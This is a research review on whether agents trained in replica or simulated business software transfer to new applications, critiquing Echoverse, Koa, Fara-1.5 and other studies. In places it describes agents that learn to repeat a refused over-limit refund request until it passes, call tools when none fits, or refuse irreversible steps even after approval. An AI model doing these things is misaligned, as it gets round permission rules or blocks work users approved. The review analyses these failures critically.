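Another experiment comes closer to varying a replica's quality. In the first version of the lodging replica, agents could not reliably operate the field for the number of guests, so many correct bookings never registered. Repairing the field raised the share of those bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. A model trained on the first version scored 16.2%, and one trained on the next version scored 38.5%. But each model was tested on its own version's tasks, so the second may have had an easier test.

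Pandya and colleagues argue that the effect of repairing the guests field can't be separated from the effect of the tasks, because a replica without a working guests field can't produce tasks that need one. This is true of the full set of tasks. But they could have trained one model on each version of the replica, using only tasks possible in both, and tested both models on a different lodging site. That would have shown whether a broken control does damage beyond the tasks it blocks, for instance by teaching the agent to avoid similar controls elsewhere.

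The lodging replica also provides some evidence of how much training on one replica helps with another. The model trained on the repaired lodging replica scored 38.5% there, and the model trained in all twelve environments scored 37.6%. Both probably took the same test, because the paper gives the same GPT-5.4 score for each. If so, training in the other eleven environments did not make the model better at booking.

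### One control in many forms

In the date-picker environment, agents train on six types of picker, such as a date range or a date of birth, across 100 pages in six visual styles. Ten more types appear only in the tests, including a scroll wheel, a timeline slider and a picker for fiscal quarters. In the filter environment, agents train on twenty types of control across 200 pages, and the tests add nine types of panel that combine several controls. Some tasks also require reasoning, such as working out the date of the last Thursday of January 2026.

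Pandya and colleagues trained separate copies of the base model in one or both of these environments. The last column of the table gives the results for the model trained in all twelve.

| Test | Base | Date pickers only | Filters only | Both controls | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers, trained types | 60.0% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 83.5% | 87.2% |
| Date pickers, new types | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
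| Filters, trained types | 76.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Filter panels, new types | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |

The strongest evidence of transfer in *Echoverse* is that training on both controls raised the score on new date pickers by 23.3 points and on new filter panels by 22.0. The percentages are consistent with tests of 150 and 145 tasks, and at those sizes each gain would be more than four standard errors.

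The researchers conclude that the model learned a rule rather than a layout. If so, little of that rule is specific to dates, because practice with filters alone raised the score on new date pickers by 16.7 points, compared with 20.0 for practice with date pickers. Practice with date pickers raised the score on new filter panels by 19.3 points, compared with 21.3 for practice with filters. The two environments overlap somewhat, since one of the trained filters is a calendar and one of the held-out panels asks for check-in and check-out dates. The rest of the effect could come from a general skill with forms, such as checking that a value has registered before pressing Submit, or only from learning when to submit and stop.

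The model trained in all twelve environments scored 87.2% on the types of date picker it had trained on and 52.0% on new types, a gap of 35 points. Some of this gap may come from habits tied to the familiar pickers, but the base model already had a gap of 26 points, so the new types were harder for it before this training. The new types aren't hard for every model, since GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% on them and 89.8% on the others.

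Adding the ten deep replicas to the two control environments raised the score on trained date pickers by 3.7 points and lowered it on new ones by 5.3 points. The drop is eight tasks out of 150, about one standard error, so it could be chance. Still, there is no sign that the replicas taught the model anything about unfamiliar date pickers that it had not learned from the control environments.

These experiments can't show that variety caused the transfer, because every copy of the agent practised on many forms of a control. They would need to include a copy trained for just as long on a single date picker. If that copy did as well on the scroll wheel and the timeline slider, a developer could save the cost of the other 99 pages. Jin and colleagues' work on varied desktop designs also lacks this kind of comparison.

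### From the replicas to live websites

Pandya and colleagues also tested the full model on live websites, using WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. They ran each benchmark both through a hosted browser service, which avoids most of the blocks that sites place on automated visitors, and through a direct connection from a data centre, which was blocked more often.

| Benchmark | Connection | Base model | After training |
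|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Hosted browser | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| WebVoyager | Data centre | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted browser | 40.5% | 43.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Data centre | 29.5% | 37.2% |

All four scores rose by 2.9 to 7.7 points. If Pandya and colleagues used all 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, the smaller of the two gains on that benchmark is less than one standard error and the larger is about two. They expected modest gains because these benchmarks mostly require an agent to read public pages, while the replicas mostly train it to change records behind a login.

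The two control environments may account for much of the improvement. Training on them alone raised the Online-Mind2Web score from 29.5% to 34.3%, well over half of the full model's gain under the same condition. This is plausible because most travel and shopping sites have date fields and filters, while few resemble a machine-learning platform.

The paper also reports that the gain on a live site is larger when the catalogue includes a replica of the same kind of site. When Pandya and colleagues added the code-hosting replica to an earlier, smaller set of training environments, the score on WebVoyager's GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. Those percentages fit 24 and 26 successes out of 41 tasks, a difference of two.

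Another reason for caution is that the earlier set's overall scores before the addition, 50.9% on WebVoyager and 29.5% on Online-Mind2Web, were exactly the same as the base model's. Training on the earlier set may have produced no gain on live sites, or the comparison may start from the base model, in which case some of the improvement came from the other environments in the set. Fan and colleagues' results on live Amazon, Airbnb and Booking are much stronger evidence that practice in a replica helps with a real product of the same kind.

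### More trajectories or more environments

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that more trajectories and tasks mainly improve an agent within one set of rules, and that it learns to adapt when the rules and interfaces change only by training in new environments. Pandya and colleagues tested this by enlarging their training set in two ways.

The first experiment used the same environments but increased the number of trajectories from 6,400 to 20,000. The average over the synthetic tests kept rising slowly, but the WebVoyager score barely changed, from 54.8% to 55.6%. The Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%, but that decline is less than one standard error on 300 tasks, so it is not evidence that extra training does harm. The flat WebVoyager score suggests that, with less than a third of the data, the model had already learned most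 of what it could from these environments about using live websites.

The two published descriptions of this test disagree. According to the paper, each environment kept its usual share of the trajectories, but Pandya and colleagues write in a blog post that they drew equal numbers from each. The blog post can't be right about the largest training sets, because 20,000 trajectories in equal parts would require about 1,670 from each of the twelve environments, and seven of them have fewer than that.

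Second, the researchers increased the number of environments from two to twelve. The synthetic average and the WebVoyager score both kept rising, and the WebVoyager score was highest with all twelve. They conclude that generalisation comes from diversity rather than volume.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because neither the paper nor the blog post states that the number of trajectories stayed fixed. If each environment brought its own trajectories, the larger sets had more data as well as more variety. The first test partly addresses this problem, since it suggests that more data alone barely improves performance on WebVoyager beyond 6,400 trajectories. But the smaller sets may have had fewer than that, depending on which environments they contained. Email and calendar together have 8,591 trajectories, while health-care billing and lodging together have only 1,460.

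The rise in the synthetic average is even harder to interpret. The average covers the same environments that the researchers were adding to training, so with each addition the agent was tested on one more environment it had trained on, and the average would rise even if no skill carried over from one environment to another. Separate scores for the environments not yet added would have been the paper's best evidence of transfer.

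A fair test of variety would keep the total number of trajectories fixed, for example by comparing 3,000 from each of two replicas with 500 from each of twelve. Researchers have run similar tests outside business software. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained one model on 20,000 programming problems of a single type and another on 20,000 problems spread over four types. The second did better on mathematics tests, which neither had trained for. *RLVE* (2025) trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of automatically generated reasoning problem, in separate runs with the same setup, and tested them on 50 other kinds. All four models scored higher when trained on more kinds, even though a single kind can supply unlimited problems. These results support the general argument for variety, but solving a new kind of puzzle is very different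 from learning to use unfamiliar help-desk software.

Experiments with simulated applications are closer to office work but less well controlled. *EnvScaler* (2026), which produced the catalogue of 191 generated tool environments, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on demonstrations from growing numbers of environments. Scores on two outside benchmarks improved most with the first twenty environments and less with later ones. Each training set was sampled from the same collection of demonstrations, so the sets with more environments presumably also contained more demonstrations.

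Another *EnvScaler* experiment compared training on the half of the environments most similar to an outside benchmark, judged by topics and tools, with training on the least similar half. Both raised the model's score well above its starting point, and the difference between them was minor. If this holds for replicas, a developer does not need to guess exactly which products its customers use.

*Agent-World* used a much larger catalogue of environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and the gains became smaller after 500. The score on one test, of web search, rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for about half of the improvement in the average.

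Wang and colleagues found that training on only ten environments was harmful, which seems to conflict with *EnvScaler*'s early gains. The training methods may explain the difference. *EnvScaler* used demonstrations in this test, whereas Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with 64 tasks in every step and up to 96 steps. Ten of their environments together contain at most 100 tasks. If the ten-environment run was as long as the others, the model practised each task about sixty times or more, compared with about twice in the main experiment. The harm may therefore have come from repeating a few tasks too many times, which a developer could avoid by writing more tasks for the same ten applications.

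### Reinforcement learning in five replicas

Finally, Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to further train the model that had been trained in all twelve environments, this time in five of the replicas: banking, code hosting, the forum, lodging and music. They used a form of GRPO on 353 tasks, chosen because the model had solved each in one, two or three of four tries.

The reward had two parts. The verifier judged the outcome from the database, and a second model used screenshots to give a point for each step that had an effect and that the next step built on. Repeated clicks, loops and aimless scrolling earned nothing. The second part gives the agent some guidance during a long task, before the database can show whether it will succeed. It might also keep training from discouraging useful checks. In the earlier ticket tracker example, opening the second page of a list would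 probably earn a point even if the list turned out to have ended.

On 125 new tasks in the same five replicas, the success rate rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. It had peaked at 69.6%, according to the blog post. The gain is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The actual uncertainty is smaller because both models attempted the same tasks.

The result concerns only the nearest kind of transfer, to new tasks in familiar software. Pandya and colleagues report no test of this model in unseen applications, on live websites or in the seven environments left out of the reinforcement learning. Testing it in those seven would have been easy and would have shown whether practice in banking and lodging made the model better or worse at email. It would not have measured transfer to new software, because the model had already learned from demonstrations in all seven. Pandya and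 colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the way past the limits of imitation, but all their evidence about live websites comes from the imitation stage.

### An office imagined by a language model

All of these replicas run real code on a real database. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent needs a working application at all, and used a language model in place of the software. When the agent tries to add a meeting to a calendar, for example, the model reads the request and writes a reply that a calendar program might give.

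The researchers tested this on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks with Word, Excel, calendars and email, which the agent operates through commands. They started with 76 recorded solutions to tasks that need only one application. Language models used these to generate 30,000 imagined trajectories, including the software's replies, for tasks that need several applications. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these trajectories. They then trained one copy of the model for 64 steps of GRPO on one-application tasks in the benchmark's own environment, which they call the real one, and another copy for the same number of steps with o4-mini imitating the applications.

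| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Two-application tasks | Three-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Imagined trajectories | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| The same, then RL in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| The same, then RL in the imagined office | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Practice in the imagined office led to slightly higher scores on both kinds of task than practice in the benchmark's environment. The percentages are consistent with about 51 two-application and 55 three-application tasks, so the agent trained in the imagined office solved two more of the former and about three more of the latter. Both differences are well under one standard error. Li and colleagues report that this agent stayed ahead on three-application tasks throughout training, but those scores come from one run tested repeatedly on the same tasks, so they are not independent evidence. The results show that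 practice in imagined software can work roughly as well as practice in the benchmark's environment, but they don't show that it works better.

They suggest that the imagined office helped by explaining the agent's mistakes. In one case, the real environment returned a short, fixed failure message, while the imagined one returned a message explaining that the proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could choose another time. If the explanations made the difference, a developer could get the same benefit by adding error messages that explain the mistake to an ordinary replica. An agent used to such help might do worse in a product that just reports "Error", although these agents did not seem to.

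The simulator also had more information than the term "imagined" suggests. The prompt in the paper's appendix gives o4-mini the task's data, a list of valid actions and the history of the agent's actions, although the abstract describes simulation without access to the benchmark's data. In the reinforcement learning for office tasks, o4-mini therefore had real records to work from and mainly had to invent the software's behaviour. It also judged whether the agent had succeeded, so it could reward an action that it had wrongly allowed.

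### How faithful a replica needs to be

Li and colleagues' fine-tuning results challenge the case for faithful replicas more than their reinforcement learning results do. Fine-tuning only on imagined trajectories, with no software running, raised the score on two-application tasks by 30 points. But the language models that wrote those trajectories can predict well how a calendar or a spreadsheet behaves. They would be much worse at predicting the behavior of a company's own claims system, whose rules are not on the public web. The tests also used the same applications and commands as the training, so the experiment does not show whether the agent can use software it has not seen.

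In Wang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, models trained with real code had higher overall scores on outside benchmarks than models trained with tools imitated by GPT-5. This was true for all three model sizes on all three benchmarks, though some of the differences were small, such as 33.5% against 31.3% for the 8B model on τ²-Bench.

Consistency is the most likely reason. If an agent closes a ticket and looks it up five steps later, a database will show it as closed every time. A language model has to generate the ticket's status from a growing history and may get it wrong, so an agent that did everything correctly sometimes sees evidence that it failed. Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on tasks that involve a single application and a known set of records, which gives a simulator fewer chances to contradict itself.

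Consistent responses from an environment may therefore matter much more to an agent's training than close resemblance to a particular product. Wang and colleagues' generated environments are consistent but imitate no real product in detail, and training in them still improved most scores on outside tests. None of the experiments so far supports Mehta and colleagues' stronger view about CoreCraft, that realism itself produces transfer. The depth experiment in *Echoverse* comes closest to supporting it, but it varied the tasks along with the replicas.

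*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to simulate environments, describes this approach as giving up determinism to cover services that developers can't easily rebuild in code, such as search engines. A ticket tracker or help desk is easier to rebuild, and reproducing its details may matter for safety even if it adds little to a benchmark score. For example, a real help desk might let only a supervisor issue refunds above $500. A model simulating it might refuse a $600 refund on one attempt and approve it on the next, and the agent would learn to ask again after a refusal.

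## Released models and vendors' own reports

Some companies already sell or release agents trained partly in replicas, and others sell the environments and publish results to promote them. Their reports cover larger models than most of the experiments so far, and some of their tests are closer to real office work. The reports are weak evidence about transfer, because AI laboratories do not publish lists of the replicas they train on. If a new model does well in a ticket tracker, outsiders cannot tell whether it trained on a copy of that tracker, a copy of a rival product or neither. They also have no version of the same model without the agent training to compare it with.

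Scores on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, don't show whether a model was trained on similar tasks. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 95.8% on the telecom tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.0%, although Claude did better on the airline and retail tasks. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 on something like telecom support, or the model may be better at guiding a customer through a repair for some other reason.

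### Koa, a specialist in customer records

In September 2026, Salesforce announced Koa, a model for working with customer records. Salesforce has published test scores from several stages of Koa's training, which makes it unusually informative for a commercial model. Salesforce started with Nemotron-3-Super, an open-weight Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on public and generated data, without customer data.

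Salesforce's customers configure their agents in a language called Agent Script, specifying the tools an agent may use and the steps for each kind of request. Chen and colleagues turned such scripts into simulated conversations. In most of the environments, a second language model played the customer, generated the tools' responses and judged the result, so Koa practised mostly on simulated software. The reward was the share of the customer's questions that the agent resolved. A question about the customer's own data counted only if the agent had found the answer through a successful tool call, so guessing the answer earned no reward.

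The reward fell to zero if the agent made the same call twice in a row. This rule discourages loops, but it could also teach a habit that doesn't suit other software. In many products, it is sensible to repeat a call to check whether a slow export has finished.

Salesforce trained the model first on public and synthetic data, then on data modelled on the company's own work. Salesforce then compressed the model by storing its parameters as 8-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run.

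| Test | Nemotron | After first stage | After Salesforce stage | Deployed Koa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, overall | 64.73% | 66.63% | 64.31% | 63.87% |
| BFCL, several turns | 54.12% | 59.50% | 57.50% | 53.50% |
| BFCL, noticing that no tool fits | 71.67% | 71.66% | 62.70% | 63.79% |
| τ²-Bench, average | 68.64% | 69.41% | 69.70% | 69.33% |
| CRM Bench (Salesforce's own) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
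| Salesforce tool calls, labelled by people | 81.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 84.8% |

Press coverage of the launch, including *Salesforce packs 27 years of CRM into Koa* (Goldstuck, 2026), gives Koa's BFCL score as 66.63%, higher than Nemotron's. That score comes from the first version of the technical paper and is for the model before its Salesforce stage. The model Salesforce deploys scores 63.87%, slightly below Nemotron.

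The Salesforce stage therefore lowered the model's BFCL score by 2.3 points and raised its score on Salesforce's own tool calls by 1.7 points. Chen and colleagues call this a favourable trade, which is reasonable for a model that will work only in Salesforce. For transfer, the most worrying change is that the model became nine points worse at noticing when no tool fits the request. The models that Wang and colleagues trained in generated environments declined similarly on one test. If nearly every practice conversation has a suitable tool, an agent can learn to always call one, which would do harm in software where it should say that it can't do what was asked.

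The gains on familiar software are also small. The percentages for the labelled tool calls are consistent with a test of 349 calls, so the improvement from Nemotron to the deployed Koa is ten calls, or about one standard error if we treat the scores as independent.

These scores also change for reasons other than practice. Compression isn't meant to teach a model anything, but the changes that followed it were as large as most of those that followed training. The share of correct function calls on CRM Bench rose from 78.0% to 84.5%, and the τ²-Bench retail score rose from 77.9% to 83.3%, while the score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell by 4 points. Salesforce used its own data to calibrate the compression, which could explain some of the gain on CRM Bench.

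One comparison in the paper is close to a test of transfer. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of Nemotron on synthetic trajectories that used only public tools, from BFCL and the airline part of τ²-Bench. This copy had no practice with Salesforce tasks, yet it scored 0.88 on CRM Bench, one point above Koa. The result is weak evidence that practice with airline bookings and public functions helps as much as practice with Salesforce's own workflows. The researchers used a very low learning rate to prevent forgetting, so the model probably changed little, and its four-point gain over Nemotron may be partly noise. CRM Bench also tests single responses, so it doesn't show whether an agent can complete a long case.

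### General models on Salesforce's home ground

Salesforce compared Koa with general models on CRM Bench and on two sets of tool calls, one labelled by people and one generated and judged by language models. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Model | CRM Bench | Calls labelled by people | Synthetic calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 78.8% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.87 | – | – |
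| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| Deployed Koa | 0.87 | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| Nemotron | 0.84 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

On CRM Bench, GPT-5.5 beat the specialist, Koa, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched it. A company choosing a model can conclude that good work in Salesforce doesn't require specialist training. But the general models did not necessarily succeed by transferring skills from other software. Vendors sell replicas of Salesforce, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on the same kind of work. Their models may also just be better than Nemotron at everything. Only a comparison of Koa with Nemotron shows the effect of the specialist training, which was a gain of three points on CRM Bench.

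The ranking is different on the calls labelled by people, with Koa narrowly ahead of Gemini and well ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 chose the right tool slightly more often than Koa (97.1% against 96.6%) but filled in the details correctly less often (78.8% against 85.1%). On the synthetic calls, GPT-5.5 got the details right 95.4% of the time. It may have done worse on the calls labelled by people because the labellers expected Salesforce's own conventions for filling in fields, which Koa could learn through practice but a general model would have to guess. Knowing those conventions is valuable to Salesforce's customers but wouldn't help in another company's help desk.

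Salesforce sells Koa, ran these tests itself and built CRM Bench. Goldstuck also reports Salesforce's claim that Koa matches or beats leading models on CRM actions "with three times fewer errors", but the claim doesn't specify the test or the rival. On the calls labelled by people, GPT-4.1 failed 1.4 times as often as Koa. Six customers were trying the model at launch, so outsiders had little chance to check these figures.

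### Full and partial success in newly built software

A better test of a general model uses software that its developer could not have copied. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, comes fairly close. It has 108 long tasks, which involve familiar desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers built for the test, including a bank, an email service and a team chat. In one task, the agent files an expense claim in an old-fashioned reimbursement portal. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives while it is working. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

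The benchmark reports two scores, which are easy to confuse. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, defines them for *N* tasks, where *s*ᵢ is the share of credit earned on task *i*:

Partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_N)/*N*

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1)/*N*

Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. If every checkpoint counted equally, an agent that met 26 of 27 in every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full completion rate of zero. An office would care mostly about full completion, because an expense claim with one wrong amount still has to go back to a person.

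The next table adds results from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on Alibaba's computer-use models, and from *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated personal computer.

| Test | Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| MyPCBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
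| MyPCBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| MyPCBench | GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| MyPCBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% |

GPT-5.5's full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 levelled off at about 13%. Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on tasks it did not complete, so it was usually partway through the work when it went wrong. XLANG Lab, which does not sell the models, ran Claude and GPT-5.5, while the Qwen scores are the developer's own. All of these scores date from mid-2026 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since.

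The same model scores 83.5% on the older OSWorld-Verified, where reported results for several recent models exceed the human level, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). The fall to 20.6% may reflect longer tasks rather than a failure to transfer to unfamiliar applications. The new tasks take people about 48 times as long, and the rate of full completion drops towards zero on the longest ones. XLANG Lab found that agents handled the individual steps well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped checks.

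That pattern suggests that the basic skill of operating an interface carries over to new sites, and that agents struggle with long tasks in general. To find out whether unfamiliarity adds to the difficulty, researchers would need to compare tasks of equal length in the new portals and in well-known products. They would need to do this soon, because XLANG Lab has released its websites and other developers can now train agents on them. A high score in 2027 may come from such training.

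Tests in real business products have the opposite weakness, because the products are well known. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 Salesforce tasks for administrators, sales staff and service agents. Agents built on open models that did well on OSWorld solved fewer than 5% of them, while the best agents built on closed models reached 39%. Skill in OSWorld's desktop programs therefore did not predict skill in Salesforce at the time. Those models are now old, so the scores do not measure current ones. The gap between open and closed models could have come from Salesforce replicas in the closed models' training, their size, or both. The same doubt applies to WorkArena++, which *World of Workflows* (2026) describes as a set of simple and combined tasks in ServiceNow.

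### Four applications built for one study

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built four applications and had two released models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, operate them by mouse and keyboard. The applications were certainly new to the models. In two, the agent moves through a simulated building to reach a destination, and in one of them, it asks a guide for directions. In the third, it explores a 3D scan and selects a part such as a drawer handle. In the fourth, it marks moving objects in a video.

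The researchers entered the agent's results in four competitions without tuning the agent for any of them, and finished first, second, third and sixth. The organisers scored the entries on official test sets, so this is one of the few results in this section that outsiders checked.

The models could not have been trained on these exact applications, so some skill must have transferred. It is harder to say how much of the success came from that skill, because specialised models within the applications did the detailed work of outlining objects, and the researchers designed the controls for an agent and supplied instructions. An agent using a company's claims system gets no such help. The applications also have no shared records, permissions or customers.

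The study's main limitation is that it doesn't test a Gemini model before its computer-use training, so it can't show whether the results come from that training or from general ability gained in pretraining. Aggarwal and Welleck also helped write *Gym-Anything*, a system for turning software into agent environments, so they have a stake in the view that training in such environments generalises.

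They also compared using the screen with using text commands for the same operations. The scores were within four points of each other, and were higher with the screen in two of the four applications. The comparison is useful for judging finished models, but Google has presumably trained Gemini on both interfaces, so developers can't use it to predict how an agent trained on only one would perform.

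### Microsoft's Fara-1.5

Microsoft has disclosed far more about its training data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three browser agents with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which Microsoft released with open weights. The agents were fine-tuned on demonstrations by GPT-5.4. About 60% of the training examples come from live websites and 12.8% from six replicas: email, calendar, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, lodging and scheduling. The replicas were early versions of the environments in *Echoverse*, which several of the same researchers worked on, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

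The 9-billion-parameter model solved 71.8% of new tasks in the six replicas, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web. Awadallah and colleagues take Fara-7B's low score as confirmation that practice on public sites generalises poorly to applications behind a login.

The paper gives another explanation for the 53-point gap. Microsoft had trained Fara-7B never to take irreversible steps, such as submitting a form or making a payment. An agent that stops before pressing Send will fail most tasks that end with a sent email, however well it understands the mail program. The new model learned to complete such steps once the user has approved them. It also had a different base model and better demonstrations. The gap therefore can't be used to estimate how much public browsing fails to transfer. The new model's 71.8% measures only its performance on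 new tasks in familiar software.

In another, better-controlled experiment, researchers built replicas of four public sites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and trained a model on demonstrations from them. They then tested it on the live sites against a model trained on only a small amount of data from unrelated sites.

| Live site | Without the replicas | With the replicas |
|---|---|---|
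| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The percentages are consistent with 150 tasks, of which the models solved 110 and 125. The difference is about two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. All four scores rose, which supports Fan and colleagues' finding that practice in a replica helps with the real product. However, the trained model had more training in total. A fairer control would have trained on the same number of extra demonstrations from replicas of four other sites. The experiment provides no evidence about software missing from the catalogue.

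The finished 9-billion-parameter model scored even higher on these four sites, at 89.8%, and it solved 63.4% of Online-Mind2Web, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. Awadallah and colleagues attribute the gains to the replicas and better task writing together, but they didn't train a copy without the replicas, and the live sites supplied nearly five times as many examples as the replicas. Microsoft ran these evaluations itself. The weights are open, so anyone with their own help-desk replica can test the model on it, which is not possible with Koa.

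### What the sellers of environments report

Companies that sell environments make the strongest claims and usually give the least detail. Deccan AI's *Introducing STARK RL Environments* (2026) says that training an agent on one interface "guarantees nothing about how it performs on the others," but gives no measurements. The statement is literally true, and the weak screen-only results in *CUA-Universe* support it. The evidence is against the stronger reading, that nothing transfers, because agents in that study also improved with a tool format they had never practised. Deccan sells environments for tools, browsers, desktops and coding, so it would benefit if customers believed they needed all of them.

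Deccan's account of a failure in Jira is more useful. GPT-5.2 had to find the status of a sub-task, which was in progress. It searched three times with the wrong terms, got no results and reported that the sub-task did not exist. Learning to try another route before concluding that a record is missing would help an agent in almost any business application. But the article doesn't show that training in Deccan's Jira environment teaches this, or that an agent that learned it there would apply it in help-desk software.

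Turing, which also sells environments, reported that its calendar tasks became much harder when they described calendars instead of naming them. The Agentic AI Foundation's article relays the company's own figures. The drop comes from wording rather than training, but it matters for every comparison between applications. If the tasks for a familiar tracker name the exact ticket and those for a held-out help desk only describe it, the scores could differ by tens of points even if the training transferred fully.

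The same article gives an example of how a faulty environment can mislead training. Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, trained a model to paint and found that attempts scored zero whenever the scoring service was down, so the model was trained as if it had painted badly. Paniego then left the affected attempts out of the comparison.

Toloka's *Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's score on enterprise tasks rose from 6.2% to 49.7% after fine-tuning on about 4,000 successful trajectories. Toloka, which sells training data, says this step was meant to teach "interface literacy", meaning how to name tools, fill in their arguments, put the calls in order and answer the customer. Much of that is format, and learning the format probably explains most of the gain.

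Salesforce makes a similar claim for eVerse, its system for simulating businesses. *Introducing eVerse* reports that training raised success on enterprise tasks from 19% to 88%, but it doesn't describe the test or the tasks held out from training. A trade-site article, *Salesforce AI Research Unveils eVerse Enterprise Simulation Framework for Agent Training*, also reports "60 percent generalization to new cases". This could mean that the agent solved 60% of new cases, or that it kept 60% of its 69-point gain. Either way, its success rate on new cases would be about 60%, well below the reported 88%. The new cases are presumably more requests of the same kind in the same software, so even this lower figure would measure generalization over only the shortest of the four distances.
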